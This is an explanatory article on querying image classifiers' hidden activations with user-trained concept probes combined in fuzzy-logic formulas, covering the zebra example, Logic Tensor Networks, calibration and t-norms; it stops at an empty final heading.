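# Querying a neural network's internal representations with user-defined concepts and fuzzy logic

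## Asking a neural network a question in logic

Logical querying is a way to examine what a trained neural network has learned. A user trains small detectors to recognise concepts such as "striped" in the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The user then combines the detectors into a logical formula and computes how true the formula is, from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The method draws on explainable AI, which is meant to make a network's decisions understandable, and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic. Users can also treat the formula as a rule and train the network further until its behaviour fits.

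The standard example is the question of whether an image classifier calls every striped, horse-like animal a zebra. An image classifier is a network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The example comes from *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021), in which Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried it on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

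### Why labels and heat maps do not answer it

GoogLeNet has a label for "zebra" but not for "striped", so its output covers only the "zebra" part of the question. A user could collect photographs of striped, horse-like animals and count how many the classifier labels as zebras. That is enough for some purposes, but the selection reflects what the user sees in the photographs. The count doesn't show whether the network detects stripes or identifies zebras from something else, such as dry grass in the background.

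Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022), describes two kinds of query to a network that do not use its internal representations. One combines the network's outputs in a formula. The other evaluates the formula on chosen groups of inputs, as when Wagner compared a network's predictions for male and female loan applicants of similar credit quality. Choosing groups works well when the inputs are table columns with names such as "reported income", but the inputs for a photograph are pixels, and nobody can write down "striped" as a condition on pixel values.

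The other familiar tool is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel of a picture by how strongly the classifier's score depends on it. A map of a zebra photograph may highlight the animal's flank, but the viewer still cannot tell whether the flank mattered for its stripes, its colour or its outline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise argues that people want to know whether the "glass" or "paper" concept mattered, and which mattered more, but that pixel scores don't measure the importance of concepts.

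Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that a heat map explains only one picture, so drawing a conclusion about zebras in general means checking many pictures one by one, and that viewers can't choose which concept the map picks up. They also tested how well people read such maps. They trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, then removed the captions to see whether each classifier had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the workers were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two kinds of heat map, so the result may not apply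 to others.

### From activations to predicates

Answering the zebra question requires the values that the network computes between the pixels and the labels. A neural network computes in layers. The first layer turns the pixel values into a new list of numbers, each later layer transforms the list it receives, and the last layer produces the scores. The numbers in the inner layers are the network's hidden activations. A layer with *m* neurons produces *m* numbers for each photograph, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in *m*-dimensional space. Each photograph therefore has a point in each layer's space. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez allow any layer to be used, but in convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet, the usual choice is the layer just before the part that assigns the labels.

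None of these numbers has a name. Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mismatch between two spaces. The network's space has pixels and neurons as its axes, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts. An interpretation of the network is a function from the first space to the second. Kim and colleagues add that this function need not be perfect and will never cover every concept people have.

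The user builds one piece of that function from examples of a concept, which is a property that a person can name and illustrate. For "striped", the user collects a set of photographs of striped things and a second set of other photographs for contrast. The concept does not have to appear among the network's labels or in its training data. The sets can be small: with 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues showed that "arms" mattered more to a classifier's "dumbbell" label than the other concepts they tried, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. The user then trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two sets apart using the network's hidden activations.

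The trained probe can serve as a predicate. In logic, a predicate is an expression that is true or false of a thing, such as "is striped", written striped(*x*), where *x* is any thing being discussed. Here *x* is a photograph, and the predicate is a function that takes the photograph and returns a number. Some predicates don't need a probe. For example, zebra(*x*) can come directly from the classifier's own score for that label. A formula joins predicates with connectives (not, and, or, if-then) and can begin with a quantifier, which specifies whether the claim is about all things or at least one.

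| Symbol | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ | not | ¬striped(*x*): *x* is not striped |
| ∧ | and | horselike(*x*) ∧ striped(*x*): *x* is horse-like and striped |
| ∨ | or | striped(*x*) ∨ dotted(*x*): *x* is striped or dotted |
| → | if ... then | zebra(*x*) → striped(*x*): if *x* is a zebra, then *x* is striped |
| ∀*x* | for all *x* | ∀*x*: zebra(*x*) → striped(*x*): all zebras are striped |
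| ∃*x* | there exists an *x* | ∃*x*: striped(*x*) ∧ ¬zebra(*x*): some striped thing is not a zebra |

In this notation the opening question becomes

$$\forall x:\ \text{horselike}(x) \wedge \text{striped}(x) \rightarrow \text{zebra}(x).$$

The querying method assigns each predicate, and the formula as a whole, a truth degree between 0 (false) and 1 (true), whereas classical logic allows only true or false. One practical reason is that probes and classifiers already produce graded scores, and rounding them to yes or no loses information.

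Most rules about photographs have exceptions, and fuzzy logic can also handle rules of this kind. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) gives an example with 14 people, some of whom smoke and some of whom are friends. Its knowledge base contains the rule that friends of smokers smoke, but it also records that *a* smokes, that *a* and *b* are friends, and that *b* does not smoke. In classical logic these statements contradict each other, and a contradiction implies every statement. With truth degrees, the rule can be mostly true, and a computer can search for the degrees that best fit all the statements.

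### The procedure in four steps

The user first trains a probe for each concept. For the zebra question, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained four probes, for stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family, each on 150 pictures of the concept and an equal number of counterexamples. Training the probes did not change GoogLeNet, because a probe only reads activations.

Next, the user writes the formula, which has to be more precise than a question in English. "Are stripes important for zebras?" could mean that everything the classifier labels a zebra is striped, or that everything striped and horse-like gets the label. A classifier can satisfy one of these claims and fail the other, but they are easy to confuse in ordinary English. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, the later journal version of the zebra work, defends formal logic on the grounds that natural language is too ambiguous to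 serve as the interface between people and networks. It also says that logic can be a barrier for users and suggests software that helps them turn their questions into formulas. Such software would have to choose between the two readings for the user, so the translation would bring back some of the ambiguity.

The third step is to compute the formula's truth degree. In a local query, which covers a single photograph, each predicate returns its truth degree, and simple arithmetic for "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" combines these into one number for the whole formula. In a global query, the user repeats the computation over many photographs and condenses the results into one number, which serves as the truth degree of "for all". Wagner and d'Avila Garcez obtained 0.98 for the zebra formula over 3,000 ImageNet pictures. The journal version points out that "for all" covers only the examples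 at hand, so its meaning is narrower than in logic, where it can range over infinitely many things.

If the answer is acceptable, the user keeps the network as it is. If not, the user adds a formula that describes the desired behaviour and trains the network further to raise that formula's truth degree. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used the quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat, as their test case because GoogLeNet labelled a picture of one as a zebra. A user who does not want quaggas counted as zebras can add a rule that reserves the label for black and white animals. After retraining, the user can query the network again and repeat the process until satisfied. The procedure does not set a required truth degree, so the user decides how high is enough.

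### Where the method came from

The probes build on the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues, who also trained a linear classifier on the activations of examples and counterexamples, but used it to find the direction in which activations move as a picture becomes more striped. They then computed whether a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which it did. This method gives one number for one concept and one label, so it does not show how "striped" and "horse-like" work together.

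Logic Tensor Networks provided the way to combine concepts. Luciano Serafini, of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, and Artur d'Avila Garcez, of City University London, devised the framework in 2016 to train networks on data and logical knowledge together. In their terminology, grounding means assigning a computable function to each symbol in a formula. In the smokers example, the functions for "smokes" and "is a friend of" are small neural networks, and training adjusts them to make the set of statements as a whole as true as possible. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2022) describes the framework in full and lists its uses up to then, including object detection and reinforcement learning. More recently, *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) presents a structural variant, and *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) addresses reasoning about time.

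Wagner and d'Avila Garcez combined the two approaches in December 2021. They used Kim and colleagues' probe as a predicate in Logic Tensor Networks, leaving out the step along the probe's direction. The original Logic Tensor Networks framework learns from data and knowledge in a single process, but they let the network learn from data first, then queried it, and added logical knowledge only if the answers showed that it was needed.

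A month later, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) published a closely related method in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*. It checks pedestrian detectors for automated driving against common-sense rules such as "limbs usually belong to a person". A standard detector has outputs for persons but not for arms or eyes, so they attached small concept models to its inner layers to find body parts. They then computed the rule's truth degree at every pixel. A low value means that the activations indicate an arm but the detector found no person nearby, so it may have missed a pedestrian. Without retraining the detector, they use the formula to raise an alarm while the system runs or to select unusual images for a person to inspect. They present their approach as the first that leaves the network unmodified, allows concepts outside its inputs and outputs,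 and uses graded confidences, though the zebra queries already had all three properties.

### Who supplies the concepts and the rule

Other methods extract descriptions from a network automatically. In his thesis, before turning to logic, Wagner tried the soft decision tree, in which an algorithm distils a network into a small tree of decisions for a person to read. He applied trees four layers deep to handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. *Toward a neurosymbolic understanding of hidden neuron activations* (Dalal et al., 2026) uses concept induction, which draws on background knowledge to find descriptions for hidden neurons. In both methods, an algorithm proposes the description and a person has to interpret it.

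In logical querying, the user supplies the formula and the examples that define its concepts. The answer therefore comes in terms the user already understands, and the same formula can be used to compare two networks. However, a query tests only what somebody thought to ask. In the caption experiment of Kim and colleagues, some networks recognised cucumbers partly by the words written into the picture. A user with probes for "green" and "elongated" but not "caption" could have run many queries without discovering this.

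## Turning a user's concept into a predicate on activations

### From examples to a truth degree

For a layer *l* with *m* neurons, let *f*ₗ be the function that takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, to the layer's *m* activations. The user's examples of a concept *C* form the positive set *P*, and the counterexamples form the negative set *N*. The probe that Wagner and d'Avila Garcez train on the two sets is linear, which means that it has one weight for each neuron, collected in a vector *w*, and a constant *b*. It gives each input the score

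$$z(x) = w \cdot f_l(x) + b,$$

where the dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A sigmoid function converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the truth degree of the concept:

$$C(x) = \sigma(z(x)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z(x)}}.$$

A score of 0 gives a truth degree of 0.5, and large positive or negative scores give values close to 1 or 0. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that *C*(*x*) is high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones, usually by minimising the cross-entropy

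$$L(w, b) = -\sum_{x \in P} \log C(x) \; - \sum_{y \in N} \log\bigl(1 - C(y)\bigr).$$

The logarithm makes the penalty steep where the probe is confident and wrong.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and training has produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1 for "striped".

| Photograph | Activations | Score | striped(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (2.0, 0.5) | 4.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Picket fence | (1.2, 0.9) | 2.4 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
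| Plain brown horse | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 − 1.0 − 1 = −1.0 | 0.27 |

The points with a truth degree of exactly 0.5 form a straight line across the plane of possible activations. The vector *w* is perpendicular to that line and points to its striped side. Kim and colleagues call this direction the concept activation vector. The predicate gives each point in the plane a truth degree, so it also depends on *b* and the length of *w*. Doubling both *w* and *b* leaves the line and the direction unchanged but raises the fence's truth degree from 0.62 to 0.73. Two probes with identical yes-or-no answers can therefore give the same formula different truth degrees.

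In his thesis, Wagner keeps a probe only if its accuracy exceeds 0.85, and otherwise concludes that the network has not learned a distinct representation of the concept. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing would give 0.5. A probe at the threshold misclassifies about one picture in seven. If three such probes made their errors independently, at least one would be wrong on about 39% of pictures. Low accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network lacks a distinct representation. Schwalbe and colleagues point out that a concept model can also fail because of poor training or a biased set of examples.

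### Choices that change what the predicate means

The user has to choose a layer, and each layer needs its own probe because the neurons of one layer do not correspond to those of the next. In a convolutional network, the early layers compute general features and the later ones compute features more specific to the labels. At an early layer, a probe for "striped" may detect only parallel edges, which a fence also has. Near the output, the concept may be hard to separate from the striped animals among the labels.

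The negative examples determine what "not striped" means. If all the striped pictures show fabrics and all the negatives show landscapes, the probe can succeed by detecting cloth. If the negatives are random photographs, it can succeed by detecting any repeated pattern, and a dotted dress may then get a high truth degree for "striped". Using pictures of dots and zigzags as negatives rules this out. Wagner used both random photographs and other patterns as negatives, drawing the random ones from ImageNet pictures that belonged neither to the concepts nor to the label under study.

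Wagner also considers missing negatives, using a small network that learns two predicates, *A* and *B*, from points on a plane. Without negative examples, the network can satisfy its training data by making both predicates true everywhere. If the examples of *A* serve as negatives for *B* and vice versa, the network learns to tell the two apart, but its answers for points that belong to neither are unreliable unless the training data includes such points. A probe on activations has the same weakness. It returns a truth degree for any photograph, even one unlike the examples, and that degree can be close to 0 or 1 because a linear score grows with distance from the dividing line.

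The third choice arises when a query uses several concepts. The user can give each concept its own sigmoid, as above, or pass all the scores through a softmax function, which makes the truth degrees add up to 1:

$$C_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a clear sky scores −3 for stripes, −4 for dots and −5 for zigzags, so all three probes classify it as negative. A second photograph, of a dress with both stripes and dots, scores 3, 3 and −5.

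| Photograph | Function | striped | dotted | zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | Sigmoids | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Clear sky | Softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Striped and dotted dress | Sigmoids | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Striped and dotted dress | Softmax | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The softmax scores the sky as mostly striped because it only compares the listed concepts with each other. Wagner describes this as the closed-world assumption that everything must belong to one of the known categories. With a softmax over two concepts *A* and *B*, the formula "*A* or *B*" holds for every input, and so does "if not *A*, then *B*". A user who queries either formula gets a high truth degree whatever the network has learned. Independent sigmoids make the open-world assumption that an input may fall under several concepts or none.

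A softmax is reasonable when the concepts exclude each other and cover every case. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez applied one to "black and white" and "colourful" in their quagga test, so that "not black and white" meant "colourful". Stripes, dots and zigzags do not cover every case, since most photographs show none of them. For such cases, Wagner suggests first using a softmax to choose between the group of known concepts and a catch-all category, then using sigmoids to assign concepts within the known group.

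### Other ways to ground a concept

A single neuron's activation can also serve as the computable function for a concept, and it is simpler than a probe. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, give every unit in a network a concept name and take its activation on an input as the truth degree of that concept. This amounts to a probe with a weight of 1 on one neuron and 0 on all the others, without the sigmoid, and it requires no examples or training. They also translate each connection between two units into a rule of the form "normally, things that are *C* are also *D*", with the connection's weight as the strength of the rule. They prove that the network's activations form a model of these rules, provided that every unit's output rises with its input and stays above 0 and no higher than 1.

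Many current networks do not meet that condition, because their activations have no upper limit. The larger difficulty for a user is that the meaning of hidden units is usually unknown, as Giordano and Theseider Dupré acknowledge. In their example, a small network trained on family relationships, one hidden unit is known to represent an old person, so they can ask whether the husband of an old person is normally old too. A user who wants to ask about stripes would first have to find a neuron that responds to stripes and little else, and there may not be one.

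Some questions concern part of an image. A convolutional layer has a list of activations for each position on a coarse grid over the image. For their pedestrian checks, Schwalbe and colleagues apply the same linear probe and sigmoid at every position, which produces a concept mask, a grid of truth degrees. Training requires images with the body parts marked. Because the grid has to be enlarged to match the image, a mask can spill over the edge of the person. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the predicted and marked regions, divided by the total area the two cover. With the best cut-off for each concept, Mask R-CNN, the larger of their two detectors, scored between 0.18 for wrists and 0.44 for eyes. They derived the marked regions from single points on the body, so some of the error may come from the labels.

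With a vision-language model, a user can describe a concept in a phrase instead of doing the work of collecting examples. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder on 400 million image-text pairs so that matching images and texts have similar vectors. To ground "concrete floor", Wagner encodes the phrase "a photo of a concrete floor" and several alternatives, measures how similar each is to the encoded image, and applies a softmax to the similarities. The alternatives (wooden, tiled and linoleum floors) come from ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday words.

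For a picture of a factory, this method gave 0.68 for linoleum and 0.32 for concrete. The two values add up to 1, so the other alternatives had almost no share, and concrete would have received nearly 1 if linoleum had not been on the list. The truth degree thus depends on which alternatives come from the database, and Wagner warns that the method works only if the phrases exclude each other. He adds that CLIP learns to ignore whatever captions tend to leave out, and that it is weak on fine distinctions such as those between flower species. The grounding also describes CLIP's representations, so it cannot show whether a different network, such as GoogLeNet, represents concrete.

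Sparse autoencoders start from the network's activations instead of the user's concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and the user can turn its strength on an input into a predicate by setting a threshold or rescaling the strength to lie between 0 and 1. Training requires no labeled examples, but someone has to work out what each feature means from the inputs that activate it, and the list may not contain the user's concept. Some systems for language models build their rules from these features.

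### Networks built around concepts from the start

All of these groundings apply to a network already trained for another purpose. One can instead design the network so that its answer has to pass through named concepts. Early designs of this kind reduced each concept to a single truth degree, which lowered accuracy. Later designs gave each concept an embedding, a list of numbers that carries more information, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

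*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which uses concept embeddings to build rules and only the concepts' truth degrees to evaluate them. For each input and label, one small neural network uses the embeddings to determine which concepts are relevant to the label, and another uses them to determine whether each concept should appear in the rule as it is or negated. In the paper's example, an object that is soft and yellow but not round is labelled "banana".

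| Concept | Truth degree | Relevant? | Form in the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 1 | no | left out | 1 |
| round | 0 | yes | not round | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | yes | yellow | 1 |

The system takes the smallest value in the last column as the truth degree of the label, and gives irrelevant concepts the value 1 so that they cannot affect the result. Here the rule "yellow and not round" gives a truth degree of 1. For a yellow ball, the same rule would give 0.

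To test whether the system could learn rules, Barbiero and colleagues trained it to add two handwritten digits without giving it the digits' labels or the rules of addition. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition, including Logic Tensor Networks. It also produced readable rules, for example that the sum is 17 if one digit is a 9 and the other is an 8.

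In such a network, the rule itself computes the answer, whereas a formula over probes is a hypothesis about a computation that happens elsewhere. But the Deep Concept Reasoner generates a new rule for each input, and the networks that generate the rules are not readable. Barbiero and colleagues combine the rules from many inputs into what they describe as an approximate overview. In one test on photographs of faces, they changed some of the concepts between training and testing. Interpretable models that used only truth degrees did little better than chance, while the Deep Concept Reasoner still did well. They attribute its performance to additional information in the embeddings about how the concepts correlate. So information that doesn't appear in a rule can influence which rule the system generates.

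The Deep Concept Reasoner took its embeddings from a concept embedding model wherever a dataset had concept labels. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) argues that this type of model produces embeddings that mix in features unrelated to the concept, and that the same concept can have quite different embeddings in different inputs. Researchers therefore still need to check what concepts represent, even when the concepts are built into the network.

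### From "the probe detects stripes" to "the network represents stripes"

A probe with high accuracy shows that some feature in the activations separates the user's two sets of pictures, but that feature may not be stripes. Suppose that one neuron responds to stripes and another to grass, and that every striped picture in the training set shows a zebra on grass, while the other pictures show neither stripes nor grass. The activations are (1, 1) for the striped pictures and (0, 0) for the rest, so the examples don't distinguish the two neurons. Training might produce *w* = (4, 4) and *b* = −4, which gives the zebras 0.98 and the other pictures 0.02. A striped shirt indoors and a plain horse on grass would both get 0.5.

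The control is to collect the two missing kinds of picture and report the truth degrees for all four groups separately. Adding these pictures to the training set also forces the probe to rely on the first neuron. If no linear probe can separate the four groups even then, that is some evidence that this layer does not represent stripes separately from grass. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the problem as common to probes and concept activation vectors, since both give a concept a score that includes the contribution of correlated concepts. It proposes auditing several concepts together instead of one at a time, which helps only with the correlated concepts that somebody has thought to include.

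Small training sets cause a different kind of error. GoogLeNet produces 1,024 numbers per picture just before its classifier, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained each probe on about 300 pictures. With more neurons than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training pictures perfectly, even if they are labelled at random. Accuracy, including Wagner's threshold of 0.85, is therefore informative only when measured on pictures the probe has not seen.

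The direction of the probe also depends on which random pictures serve as negatives. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) analysed this effect mathematically and checked the result on four kinds of data. They found that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Halving the typical deviation, which is the square root of the variance, therefore takes four times as many random pictures. To address the same problem, Kim and colleagues trained each vector many times against different random sets and discarded concepts whose scores were not consistent. Neither method corrects a poor choice of positive examples. *ICON decomposition* reviews earlier studies and reports that concept scores can shift substantially after small changes to those examples, or when a different dataset is used for the audit.

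A probe can also learn to compute a concept itself instead of reading it from the network's representations. A photograph's pixels contain all the information about its stripes, so a large enough probe could learn to detect stripes from the pixels alone. This is the main reason for keeping probes linear. Even a linear probe can do fairly well on a network with random weights, though, because random layers preserve much of the information in the picture. A user can check for this by training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe scores 0.90 there and 0.92 on the trained network, training the network has contributed little to detecting stripes.

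As a second check, researchers who work on language models give each word an arbitrary label and see whether the probe can learn those labels too. For pictures, one could group objects at random, such as teapots and violins against buses and owls. If a probe learns this grouping as easily as it learns stripes, it is flexible enough to fit almost any grouping.

Results can also depend on the layer. According to *ICON decomposition*, adjacent layers of the same network often give inconsistent importance scores for the same concept. Wagner compared his truth degrees with the scores of Kim and colleagues for three concepts at nine layers of GoogLeNet, using 30 pictures of zebras. The truth degrees remained stable across layers, while the other scores differed significantly. He counts this as an advantage of his method, but the two numbers measure different things. The truth degree depends on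 whether a probe can find stripes at a layer, while the score of Kim and colleagues depends on how the "zebra" output responds when the activations move in the direction for stripes. Stripes can be easy to detect at every layer even if their effect on the output varies. The zebra pictures also cannot show whether the nine probes agree on pictures without stripes. A better control would compare the probes picture by picture on a set that includes pictures with and without stripes.

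A probe that passes all these checks is evidence that the layer contains information about stripes, but not yet that the network uses that information.

### Calibration

Even a probe that detects the right thing can give misleading truth degrees. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the pictures to which it gives 0.7 for "striped", 70% are striped. In symbols,

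$$\Pr\bigl(x \text{ is striped} \mid \text{striped}(x) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error. To compute it, the user groups the pictures by confidence, finds the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size.

Suppose a probe for "striped" gives 0.7 to 100 photographs, of which only 50 are striped. The error may do little harm if the user sees this value directly, because they could learn to read 0.7 as 0.5. But a formula combines the value with others before the user sees it. One common way to compute "and" is to multiply the values. If a calibrated probe for "horse-like" gives one of these photographs 0.9, the result for "horse-like and striped" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With the correct value for stripes, it would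 be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so a user who accepts anything above 0.5 would accept a photograph they should have rejected.

Calibration errors that differ between probes can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a picture scores 0.7 for "striped" and 0.6 for "dotted", but the striped probe is right half the time at its score and the dotted probe is right 80% of the time at its score. A formula that compares the scores will treat the picture as more striped than dotted, although the evidence for dots is stronger. Schwalbe and colleagues argue that poor calibration violates the basic assumption that a higher truth value means more truth. This applies to formulas that combine several probes, but it is too strong for a single probe, which can be overconfident and still rank pictures correctly.

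To address this, they calibrate the probe and leave the network unchanged. Training normally yields a single best set of weights. They use the Laplace approximation to estimate how far the probe's weights could vary and still fit the examples, and they account for that uncertainty in the output. This tends to pull the truth degree towards 0.5 where the examples provide little evidence. The method takes little computation because a probe has few weights, and it improved results slightly in their experiments.

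Calibration also depends on how common the concept is. A probe trained on equal numbers of striped and other pictures may be perfectly calibrated for that mixture, so that a picture with a truth degree of 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3 of being striped. If only 2% of the pictures in a query are striped, those odds must be multiplied by 2/98, which lowers the probability that the picture is striped to about 5%. The user can correct for this by subtracting 3.9, the natural logarithm of 98/2, from *b*. The correction requires an estimate of how common stripes are in the new collection, and it assumes that the striped and unstriped pictures there resemble those in the training set.

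## And, or and not with degrees of truth

A probe returns a truth degree for one concept, but a query joins several. If a photograph gets 0.8 for "striped" and 0.7 for "horse-like", the user needs a truth degree for "striped and horse-like". Classical logic covers only the values 0 and 1, so the user has to pick a rule for values in between. The three usual rules give this photograph 0.7, 0.56 and 0.5.

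### Three ways to compute "and"

In fuzzy logic, a rule for "and" is a t-norm, short for triangular norm. It is a function *T* that takes two truth degrees, returns a third, and meets four conditions:

- The order of the parts makes no difference: *T*(*a*, *b*) = *T*(*b*, *a*).
- The grouping makes no difference: *T*(*a*, *T*(*b*, *c*)) = *T*(*T*(*a*, *b*), *c*).
- Raising one part never lowers the result: if *b* ≤ *c*, then *T*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *T*(*a*, *c*).
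- A completely true part changes nothing: *T*(*a*, 1) = *a*.

Because *b* is at most 1, the last two conditions give *T*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *T*(*a*, 1) = *a*. A conjunction is therefore never truer than its least true part, and it is 0 if any part is 0. On the values 0 and 1, every t-norm gives the same result as the classical "and".

Querying systems usually compute "not A" as 1 − *a*. The rule for "or", called a t-conorm, then follows from the rule for "and", because "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)":

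$$S(a, b) = 1 - T(1 - a,\; 1 - b).$$

Schwalbe and colleagues compare three logics for their pedestrian rules:

| Logic | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 − *a* | min(*a*, *b*) | max(*a*, *b*) |
| Product | 1 − *a* | *a* · *b* | *a* + *b* − *a* · *b* |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − *a* | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | min(1, *a* + *b*) |

The Łukasiewicz "and" adds up how far each value falls short of full truth. A value of 0.8 falls 0.2 short and 0.7 falls 0.3 short, so their conjunction falls 0.5 short, giving 0.5. The minimum, product and Łukasiewicz versions are the natural candidates because every continuous t-norm can be built from rescaled copies of them.

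| Formula | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, at 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| A or B, at 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Five concepts joined by "and", each at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| A and not A, at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A or not A, at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Logicians who study Gödel and product logic normally use a stricter negation, which is 1 if *a* is exactly 0 and 0 otherwise. It would be useless here because a sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, so "not striped" would be false for every photograph.

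### Which classical laws fail

All three logics keep double negation and the link between "and" and "or" used above. They differ on the other laws people use to rephrase sentences.

| Classical law | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and A" has the same value as "A" | holds | fails | fails |
| "A and not A" is always 0 | fails | fails | holds |
| "A or not A" is always 1 | fails | fails | holds |
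| "A and (B or C)" has the same value as "(A and B) or (A and C)" | holds | fails | fails |

No t-norm preserves all the laws of classical logic. Suppose "A and A" always equals "A", so that *T*(*a*, *a*) = *a*. For any *b* at least as large as *a*, *T*(*a*, *b*) cannot be below *T*(*a*, *a*) = *a*, and it cannot be above *a* either. So *T* must be the minimum, which gives "A and not A" a value of 0.5 when *a* is 0.5, whereas classical logic requires 0.

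Two wordings of the same question can get different answers. For example, if a photograph scores 0.5 for each of "horse-like", "striped" and "dotted", Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.5 for "horse-like and (striped or dotted)" but 0 for "(horse-like and striped) or (horse-like and dotted)". Product logic gives 0.38 and 0.44. A program that simplifies a user's formula by classical rules could therefore change the result without anyone noticing, and a comparison between two networks is fair only if it uses the same wording for both.

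### Long queries

The differences grow with the number of concepts. Suppose a query joins five concepts with "and". One photograph satisfies four well and is borderline on the fifth, while another is borderline on all five.

| Truth degrees | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |

Gödel logic gives these photographs the same score because it counts only the weakest part. The product separates them, but its values shrink as the formula grows. A user who accepts anything above 0.5 would reject a photograph that scores 0.9 on each of seven concepts, because 0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48. Łukasiewicz logic gives 0 once the concepts' shortfalls from 1 add up to 1, which happens at ten concepts with 0.9 each, and all photographs past that point get the same score. A cut-off that works for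 a formula of two concepts is therefore a poor guide for a formula of eight, unless the operators are Gödel's.

Long chains of "or" have the opposite problem, because many weak values can combine into a high one. The pedestrian rule of Schwalbe and colleagues begins "if this pixel shows an eye or an arm or ...". If five body-part detectors each return 0.2, the Gödel value is 0.2, the product value is 0.67 and the Łukasiewicz value is 1, so under Łukasiewicz logic five weak detections would count as a certain body part.

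Gödel logic depends only on the order of truth values, not on the distances between them (Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, 2021, *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*). If the user doubles the weights and constant of every probe in a formula, the truth degrees become more extreme. The Gödel operators still rank the photographs in the same order, but the product may reorder them. If only one of the probes becomes more extreme, the Gödel operators may reorder them too.

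### "Somewhat striped" and "probably striped"

The quagga had stripes on its head, neck and shoulders and a plain brown rump. A value of 0.6 for "striped" could mean that the quagga is somewhat striped, with no uncertainty about how its coat looks. The same 0.6 could mean that a blurred animal in a photograph, which is either a zebra or a donkey, is probably striped. A sharper photograph would move the blurred animal's value towards 0 or 1 but leave the quagga's at 0.6.

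Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability 0.5 each. On a single toss, the probability of "heads and tails" is 0, while the probability of "heads and heads" is 0.5. Both compounds have parts with probability 0.5, so no function of those two numbers can give the right answer for both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the two theories differ in that mainstream fuzzy logic is truth-functional, meaning that the truth degree of a compound depends only on the truth degrees of its parts, while probability theory is not truth-functional.

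A probe's output looks more like a probability than a degree of truth. Its training pictures are labelled either "striped" or "not striped", and the cross-entropy penalty pushes the output towards the share of similar pictures labelled "striped". A fuzzy query treats that number as a degree of truth.

Letting 0.6 mean that 60 people in 100 would call the animal striped suits the quagga quite well, but it doesn't reconcile the readings, because votes combine the way probabilities do. The number of people who would call the quagga both striped and horse-like depends on whether the same people say yes to both.

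### What a t-norm claims about co-occurrence

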